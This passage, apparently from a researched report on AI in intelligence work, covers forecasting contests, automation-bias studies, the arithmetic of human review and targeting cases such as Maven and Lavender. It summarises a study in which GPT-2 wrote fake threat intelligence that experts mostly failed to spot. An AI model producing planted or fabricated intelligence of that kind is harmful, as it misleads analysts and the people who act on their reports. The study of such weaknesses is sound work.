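Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that are a year or more behind those an agency could buy today. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that tested people with and without it. The 54 may be unusual, since researchers are more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it can finish without help.

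AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from searching 15,495 records to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30 at each stage. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. The researchers say that larger independent audits are still needed to find out how many eligible papers the agents missed. An agency that uses software to sort its intercepts also needs audits to find out how many relevant ones the software missed.

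### AI against good forecasters

Forecasting contests test AI alone on a task analysts are paid to do. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular competition between AI systems, which it calls bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots made forecasts on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

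*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question in the latest round. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100, so this was effectively a tie. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

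In the spring round, Metaculus compared the professionals with a team of bots that had finished in the top ten, and some of those will have been lucky. An agency wouldn't have this advantage, because it has to choose its system before the events happen. Combining every system on the market wouldn't solve the problem either. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

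Other contests give similar results. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has had to estimate how they would have done since. It planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026.

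Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while its own forecasters held steady on a question about the US central bank and were right. It also objects that contest questions are short-term. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, and it cites Metaculus as reporting that professionals always win "by a large margin", which the 2026 rounds no longer support. Its point about prices still applies to intelligence. There is no market price for what a foreign general said in private, so a system that owes much of its accuracy to market prices would lose that help on a classified question.

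The contests may also overstate how well people forecast without AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, points out that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals on Metaculus do this, the tie is between AI alone and people with AI, and the professionals would presumably score lower without it. The article also says contest wins are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests, and lists remaining faults in AI forecasters, including overconfidence and a failure to make connections that other forecasters would make.

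### From public questions to secret ones

The evidence that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent is weak, so a finding that AI matches superforecasters does not establish that it beats analysts. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* describes the 30 per cent figure as a common misconception. The study behind it tested a project's best method of combining many people's forecasts, and surprisingly few studies compare experts with skilled generalists. The Canadian analysts' Brier score is not comparable with a bot's either, because the analysts and the bot answered different questions, and a forecaster can get a better score by having easier ones.

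The skill that should transfer best is answering plain forecasting questions with a deadline, such as "Will the Syrian government use sarin again before 1 August?" An AI system can look up how often such attacks have followed one another and read the local press in Arabic, as one system read election results in Amharic for a Metaculus question. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a company that sells AI forecasts, has already worked for the British government.

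Conditional judgements, such as whether a missile strike would make another sarin attack less likely, are a harder case. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected gradual improvement. The contests don't include explanations of past events, because the organisers need an outcome they can check. Conditional judgements and explanations together made up 40 per cent of the judgements in the Canadian reports.

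Adversaries are mostly missing from these studies too. A car company has little reason to deceive a forecasting bot about its deliveries, but the Syrian and Russian governments had strong reasons to shape what people believed about Khan Shaykhun. The German experiment did include articles from both sides, and the AI's benefit became hard to detect on the questions that needed an argument. But nobody was trying to fool deepCOM in particular, so the experiment was still an easier test than real work would be.

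The result may also depend on which secret reports the model can read. If security rules keep it off the most sensitive ones, the analyst knows more than the model and is more likely to be the stronger of the two, as people were with the birds, so the combination might beat both. If the agency gives the model every report, the analyst loses that advantage, and the pair may end up like the people judging hotel reviews. No published experiment has varied access in this way, but it would be fairly cheap for an agency to try.

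An agency could also compare AI with its analysts by using its archive of old reports and the forecasts based on them. AI forecasting companies already train their systems on snapshots of past data, so that the systems predict events without seeing what came next. The agency could similarly give an AI only the cables it held on a given day, ask for a probability, and compare that with what its analysts wrote at the time. Because the model may have learned the outcome from its training data, the agency would have to use events that happened after that data ends or that never became public.

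To measure the third error rate, an agency could score the probabilities its analysts file before and after seeing the AI's. But if analysts were wrong 10 per cent of the time and the AI 7 per cent, and their errors were unrelated, the agency would need about 1,350 questions, each answered by both, to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. The Canadian division took more than six years to produce that many scorable forecasts, so several offices would probably have to pool their forecasts.

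## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

An agency that doesn't know whether its analysts or its models make fewer errors can have a person check a model's work. Most plans for automated intelligence include such a check. NGA's former director thought people might need to double-check the agency's models in targeting and warning, and the CIA expects its officers to manage teams of AI agents. But review improves the result only if reviewers find enough of the machine's errors without introducing too many errors into its correct work.

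### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If triage software doesn't flag an order for protective suits at a Syrian air base, for example, the analyst never looks into it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. The software's draft might say the suits went to the air base when they went to a hospital, and the analyst signs it. Review can catch errors of commission, but a reviewer who sees only the machine's output cannot catch errors of omission.

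Automation bias has contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot missile system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its method of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an organisational habit of leaving the system on automatic settings.

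Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. They were under extreme stress, which may explain the mistake better than any general distrust of machines. Either way, leaving the final decision to people did not prevent the error. A reviewer who deletes a correct warning from a machine's draft makes the same kind of mistake.

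Automation bias tends to get worse as machines become more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a model gets 1 per cent of drafts wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 a day will receive about one faulty draft each working week. Reading the other 99 in every 100 drafts carefully turns up nothing, so the reviewer learns that skimming is nearly always safe and gets little practice at recognising mistakes. Pressure to work faster will make skimming more tempting.

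A more accurate model can be worth having even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent, and the share of errors its reviewer catches falls from 50 to 20 per cent. The errors that get through then fall from 20 to eight per 1,000 reports. But the reviewer, who reads about as much as before, now catches two errors instead of 20.

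### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

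After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds to look and with parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

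People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rate at 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

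These figures count every switch, including good ones from a wrong answer to a right one. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so it was reasonable to listen to advice. People who got all five right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Skilled analysts may likewise be harder for a machine to sway, which would protect them from its errors but also lead them to reject some correct advice.

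Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that they tested one military task and surveyed the public, not people who work in national security. The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues partly fills that gap.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the comparison group. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, while its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent. The ratio is similar in both.

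The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The public switched about equally often in all these conditions.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

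The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, which seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which would give about 519 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

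They also say they couldn't test errors of omission or prove that the cadets' training made the difference. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent while practising against the public's 52. They took the test three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar, although the researchers argue that this doesn't undermine the comparison. The cadets also had only a few seconds to identify an aircraft, whereas a working analyst might have an hour to check a draft. The results are encouraging about young officers, but they are little guide to how many errors an intelligence reviewer would catch.

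### Checking figures that an AI has extracted

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a reviewer's job. In it, 2,784 people in the United States checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves so that they could control the errors.

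The first three answers were either all right or all wrong. Of the other seven, which the researchers scored, four were wrong. Participants judged about two-thirds of these seven correctly, but how well they did depended on the type of error:

| Error in the AI's answer | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
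| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

Anyone can catch a mistyped number by comparing two numbers, but catching a breach of the rules requires understanding what the number means. The participants also had trouble recognising correct answers. Only 21 per cent accepted one that required knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

This suggests another reason why a better machine's errors are harder to catch. If a model makes 60 typing errors and 40 errors of meaning in a large batch of reports, reviewers would catch about 62 per cent of them at the rates in the table. If a newer model makes only ten typing errors and 30 errors of meaning, the same reviewers, working just as hard, would catch about 44 per cent. Similarly, an analyst is more likely to notice a wrong date in a draft about Khan Shaykhun than an unjustified step from "the aircraft was Syrian"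 to "the president gave the order".

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected an answer. They let more errors through than the other half, presumably because accepting was less work, but they also rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 for the others, though the difference was not reliable after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Making rejection more laborious therefore reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and which kind matters more depends on the machine and the task.

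A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. They were more accurate overall in this experiment, where most of the scored answers were wrong, but might not be with a machine that is usually right.

Beck and colleagues couldn't include a group that worked without AI answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better by reading the tables themselves. The participants were online workers, and the researchers caution that experts may behave differently.

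### Experts and planted reports

Experts also struggle when they have only the text to judge by. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, tested ten cybersecurity professionals with an average of 15 years' experience. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on security news, technical reports and records of software flaws, then gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and had it write the rest. One of its fakes described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, as Russian.

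Each professional judged 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes. Together they accepted 220 of the 280 fakes as true (79 per cent) and 206 of the 280 genuine texts (74 per cent). They were right 47.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also prints an accuracy of 36.8 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The professionals weren't allowed to look anything up, but an analyst at work could check in a few seconds which country APT41 belongs to. The result therefore shows how poorly experts detect fakes by reading alone, which matters most for reviewers who have no time to do more than read.

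A later study with a newer model got a similar result. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, asked 10 cybersecurity analysts and 11 students to sort 50 genuine samples from 50 written by a small language model. They judged 57 per cent of the fakes to be genuine, the same share as for the genuine samples. The researchers had picked the most convincing fakes, so participants would probably mistake fewer ordinary ones for genuine.

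Pietrzak and colleagues gave the same 100 samples to four AI models. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 87 per cent right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 85, Llama 4 got 66 and GPT-4o got 52. A second model may therefore review such texts better than a person, if the agency picks the right model. But these models were tested on recognising machine-written text, which is a different skill from recognising false text. An agency that uses a model to write drafts needs a reviewer who can spot false claims, even well-written ones.

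### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the share of outputs that are wrong is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors the reviewer missed, and the second covers the errors the reviewer introduced. Review lowers the error rate only if

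f < ec ÷ (1 − e)

Real values of e for intelligence systems are scarce. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found only one system for open-source intelligence with a measured overall rate of invented content. The rate was 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce.

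Suppose, then, that a machine gets 4 per cent of its reports wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors. In 1,000 reports there are 40 errors, and the reviewer corrects 20. If the reviewer also overturns 20 of the 960 correct reports, the gain disappears. Review therefore helps only if f is below about 2.1 per cent. The limit gets stricter as the machine improves:

| Machine's error rate | Highest f at which review helps, if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | The same, if the reviewer catches 80% |
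|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 8.9% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.08% |

If a machine is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one in 200 correct reports. The professionals whom Ranade and colleagues tested caught 21 per cent of the fake texts and rejected 26 per cent of the genuine ones, which is far above that limit. At those rates, their review would be more accurate than accepting every text only if more than 55 per cent of the texts were fake.

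Participants in *Bias in the Loop* improved on the answers they checked because more than half of those answers were wrong. But a reviewer who judges both correct and incorrect outputs with two-thirds accuracy leaves a third of them wrong, however accurate the machine is. Participants who saw three correct answers at the start behaved much like those who saw three wrong ones, so the experiment gives little evidence that people overturn fewer answers once they learn that a machine is reliable.

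The formula assumes that the reviewer's decision is final. If a second person instead considers each objection and the reviewer's reason for it, a mistaken objection mostly causes delay. Beck and colleagues suggest something similar for checking data, where one group judges whether answers are right and another corrects those the first group flags. An agency with a very accurate model will probably need this second check, because few reviewers are likely to keep f below half a per cent alone.

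### When a few errors matter most

The formula counts every error equally, which can mislead when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose 39 of the 40 errors in 1,000 reports are minor, and the other, a missed sign of a sarin attack, does as much harm as 500 minor errors.

| Arrangement | Wrong reports | Expected harm, in minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 539 |
| Reviewer catches half of errors of both kinds, overturns 5% of correct reports | 68 | about 318 |
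| Reviewer catches 20 minor errors but not the missed attack, overturns 1% of correct reports | about 30 | about 529 |

The first reviewer greatly increases the error rate but cuts the harm by about two-fifths. The second lowers the error rate by a quarter but barely reduces the harm. A manager who looked only at error rates would wrongly promote the second reviewer.

The second reviewer's pattern is realistic because an adversary who plants a report wants to deceive the analyst as well as the machine. The errors that matter most may therefore be those the reviewer is least likely to catch, and an average catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would not show this.

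The table also assumes that overturning a correct report always does only minor harm. If the report was a true warning, overturning it could be as bad as missing the attack, as it was on the Vincennes. An agency should therefore measure c and f separately for warnings, and could make it harder for one person to delete a warning than to change a date.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

One possible remedy is to show reviewers the machine's confidence in each answer. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

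The AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one.

| AI working alone | Separation score | People before advice | People after advice |
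|---|---|---|---|
| 66% right | 0.50 | 57% right | 67% right |
| 66% right | 0.76 | 55% right | 69% right |
| 66% right | 0.89 | 53% right | 73% right |
| 66% right | 0.99 | 53% right | 78% right |
| 55% right | 0.99 | 57% right | 78% right |

When the AI gave good confidence figures, people using it did much better than people or the AI alone, a gain that most experiments have not shown. Even the least accurate AI helped as much as any other, because people could tell when to ignore it. People do best when they take the AI's answer whenever, given its stated confidence, it is more likely to be right than their own.

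An AI's confidence helps a reviewer decide which answers to check only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right 66 per cent of the time and always reports 66 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use that confidence to pick out the likely errors. Li and Steyvers found that language models vary widely in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so an agency should test for this before buying a model.

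The experiment favoured the remedy because participants saw the right answer after every round, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. Analysts often wait months for an answer or never get one. The remedy may also fail against deception, because a planted report could make the model highly confident in the wrong conclusion.

A popular remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. These experiments can't show whether this helps, because everyone in both aircraft studies and the dot study answered first, which left no comparison group. Judging first doesn't prevent all errors, since members of the public still followed about 18 per cent of the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds. An agency could test the remedy by having a random half of its reviewers write down their own view before they open the draft.

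The West Point results are weaker evidence for training than they appear, because Kahn and colleagues compared two existing groups and didn't assign anyone to be trained. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but knowledge of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for other differences. The cadets' advantage may come from their military education, the kind of person who applies to West Point, or something else. The survey of 9,000 people is also a reason to be careful with short courses, because people with moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers most often. Training in the subject being analysed seems at least as promising, since many people missed errors that they needed to understand emissions rules to catch.

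An agency can also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in the drafts they check. If it planted 40 in a month's drafts and a reviewer caught 20, it could estimate that the reviewer catches between about 35 and 65 per cent of such errors. It would have to remove the ones the reviewer missed before the drafts went out. Planting errors would also make them less rare, which might keep reviewers alert. *Bias in the Loop* gives some reason to doubt this, since people who met three errors in a row at the start were no better at catching later ones. Beck and colleagues didn't test spreading planted errors through a task, but they propose it for future research.

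The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones. A reviewer could do very well on a test full of mistyped numbers and still miss most errors of meaning. The agency also needs to know f, the rate at which the reviewer overturns correct drafts, and planted errors can't measure that. Measuring it would take hundreds of drafts that a better judge had already confirmed as correct. If a reviewer overturned ten out of 500, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 4 per cent. If the machine gets 4 per cent of its reports wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, that range is too wide to show whether review helps.

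## How much faster intelligence becomes, and what the speed costs

AI can give reviewers more or less time to catch errors, depending partly on what it speeds up. AI may shorten the time to find material, which is how long an analyst takes to gather the relevant reports and images. It may also shorten the time to a finished product, which also includes weighing the evidence, writing, checking and approval, or the time to a decision, which runs until an official or commander acts.

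The gains in speed are clearest in finding material. In 2007, long before language models, the NSA began using a system in Iraq that combined intercepts with satellite images, reports of enemy movements and material captured in raids, to help protect troops from roadside bombs. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that the system got information to troops in hours or even minutes, where it used to take days or weeks. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's main AI programme for military intelligence. Cukor said that before the programme, staff spent 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. That is a rough estimate from the man who led the effort to fix the problem, but if it is right, making the gathering ten times faster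 would make the whole job nearly eight times faster.

AI speeds up written assessments less, because more of the work comes after the material is found. An analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source checks and approval, according to an article in The Cipher Brief. Suppose an assessment takes 24 hours: eight to find the material, four to draft, and 12 for colleagues' comments, source checks and approval. If AI drafts it instantly, the process still takes 20 hours, which is only 1.2 times faster. If AI also finds the material ten times faster, the process takes 12.8 hours, which is 1.9 times faster.

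Checks by people now take up 94 per cent of the time. Even a manager who values the checks can deliver the assessment in six hours only by cutting them.

### Which judgements are worth having sooner

Speed matters most when the facts change quickly and somebody can still act on them. If a mobile missile launcher will drive away in 20 minutes, a fairly good report after 15 minutes is more useful than a perfect one after 25. Speed also matters for a warning that Syrian aircraft are being loaded with sarin, because each minute saved gives people more time to take shelter. AI seems well suited to such fixed deadlines, since the German soldiers who had 25 minutes to answer factual questions did much better with it.

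Saving a few minutes hardly matters when judging whether a rival state intends to invade its neighbour in the next ten years. The evidence builds up over months, and the officials who read the judgement are planning budgets and alliances. A two-day delay does them little harm, and in that time an analyst might find a report that contradicts the others.

Many questions fall between these extremes, so an agency has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from being wrong. Suppose an hour of checking lowers the chance of a wrong judgement from 10 to 5 per cent. The hour is worth taking unless the delay would do more than a twentieth of the harm of a wrong judgement. Delay will often do that much harm in the case of the missile launcher, but almost never in the case of the rival's intentions.

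### Twenty people and a targeting cell

The best-documented case of AI speeding up intelligence is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It puts data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. Computer vision marks possible targets, analysts confirm or reject them, and the software passes requests to the commanders who approve strikes and the units that fire. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS says staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems.

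*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Using the system, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history.

Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco's study for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the saving Probasco found was in the number of people needed for the same performance. The study is based on interviews and a visit to a development exercise, and it omits most details of the system because the military still uses it. It doesn't define "performance" or give an error rate. The study is therefore good evidence that a small team can do the work of a very large one in exercises, but it can't show whether the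 small team picks the wrong target more often.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS believes Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but it gives no error figures either.

### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as they could have managed before. That is one every 86 seconds. The Cipher Brief puts the total at roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days.

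Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, quotes him and adds that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and gave their coordinates. But the two militaries had spent thousands of hours preparing target lists before the war, so the pace of the strikes reflects how fast they could use existing intelligence as well as how fast they could produce new intelligence.

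On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account, in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision.

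The mistake began with outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed new walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017, and play markings on the ground in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the main target database. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. Maven therefore received data that labelled the school as a military site, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day.

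Nothing published so far shows that the software misread an image of the school. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Software can compare old satellite images with new ones, and a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

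The investigators later said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information, which makes it harder to clear the technology completely. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that somebody had checked the information, this was automation bias, even though the machine itself had made no error.

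Speed made the problem worse because the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets, and staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the list-making that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. The officials couldn't say whether a review by the team would have caught the mistake.

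Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date, for reasons of "expediency". *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development software. It isn't clear whether the staff who expected Maven to warn them could see these alerts. If they couldn't, connecting the systems would help, though better warnings wouldn't change what a commander did if he or she had already decided to ignore them.

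More time alone would not have been enough, because slow human procedures had already failed for seven years. Somebody would also have had to look at a new image. But a school building can't move, so nothing about this target required a judgement in minutes. The hurry came from wanting to hit many places before Iran could respond. That may be a sound military reason for striking quickly, but staff could have checked the fixed targets beforehand.

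They could also have used AI to do it. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence on a target for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some. Software that can assemble 1,000 targets in a day can presumably compare each of them with a recent photograph, so a faster process can include more checks if someone asks for them.

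Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how often the campaign hit the wrong place. UN investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The Pentagon still hadn't published its own report in October, and officials planned to hold it back until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Cohen found that by early July the military hadn't ordered the full review of intelligence that usually follows a notable strike. Without an error rate, outsiders can't tell whether accuracy improved or declined. Even if the rate stayed the same, striking ten times as many targets would produce ten times as many mistakes.

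### How long officers looked at Lavender's names

In Gaza, the dispute is over review time. Israel's military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) summarises the first reports, which came from the Israeli magazine +972 and relied on anonymous intelligence officers. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said they knew Lavender was right only about 90 per cent of the time.

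One source described the people in the process as a "rubber stamp" and said they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. According to the extract published by Longreads (2024), the army didn't require officers to examine the raw intelligence early in the war. One officer could get through 37,000 names in about five working weeks at 20 seconds each, compared with about three years at ten minutes each. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking that someone is male would remove very few of them.

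The Israeli military replied that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Alongside this, The Conversation cites someone in Israeli intelligence who told another outlet in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 described a more careful process. As The Jerusalem Post summarises it, an analyst vetted each recommendation and a senior officer then decided whether to add it to the "target bank". In a footnote citing the investigation, Kahn and colleagues conclude that the first reports of decisions made in seconds were likely incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

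The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army can require an independent examination that some of its officers finish in 20 seconds. The vetting process may also belong to another system, Gospel, since the Jerusalem Post's summary goes on to describe software that searches satellite images for buried rocket launchers and new tunnels. According to the NZ Herald, which carried the Post's investigation, Gospel could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets so the military could keep up the pace of its campaign.

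The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own work, so it can't be generalized to the whole army. But the military's reply describes a rule, which is poor evidence of how long officers actually spend following it. Records of when officers opened and approved each name would settle much of the dispute, but if such records exist, they aren't public.

### Machine plans against human plans

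Working faster doesn't always mean making more mistakes. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which military staff and AI tools made plans for the same kinds of problem. In the second experiment, they planned air strikes by matching available aircraft and weapons to a list of targets.

| | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, plans produced | 3 in about 16 minutes | 10 in about 8 seconds |
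| DASH 3, time taken | about 19 minutes | under a minute |
| DASH 3, share of plans that were valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The AI in DASH 2 was about 400 times as fast per plan, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that not all of its plans would have worked. DASH 3 had much better results. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the figures in the table, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one AI tool produced more plans than the people did, in less time and with fewer errors. Breaking Defense also reports that machine and human errors were about equally common in an earlier wargame by the same team.

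DASH 3 compares the best AI tool with typical human performance, which is a little unfair to the people, though a sensible buyer would choose the best tool. The figures also come from the office that ran the experiment, but the gap between 97 per cent and 48 per cent is still large.

These experiments tested planning rather than intelligence analysis, and the planners already knew what the targets were. Someone can check a plan's validity by asking whether the aircraft have enough fuel and arrive in time, but no such check exists for a judgement about who ordered a gas attack. A valid plan to strike the Minab compound would still have hit the school.

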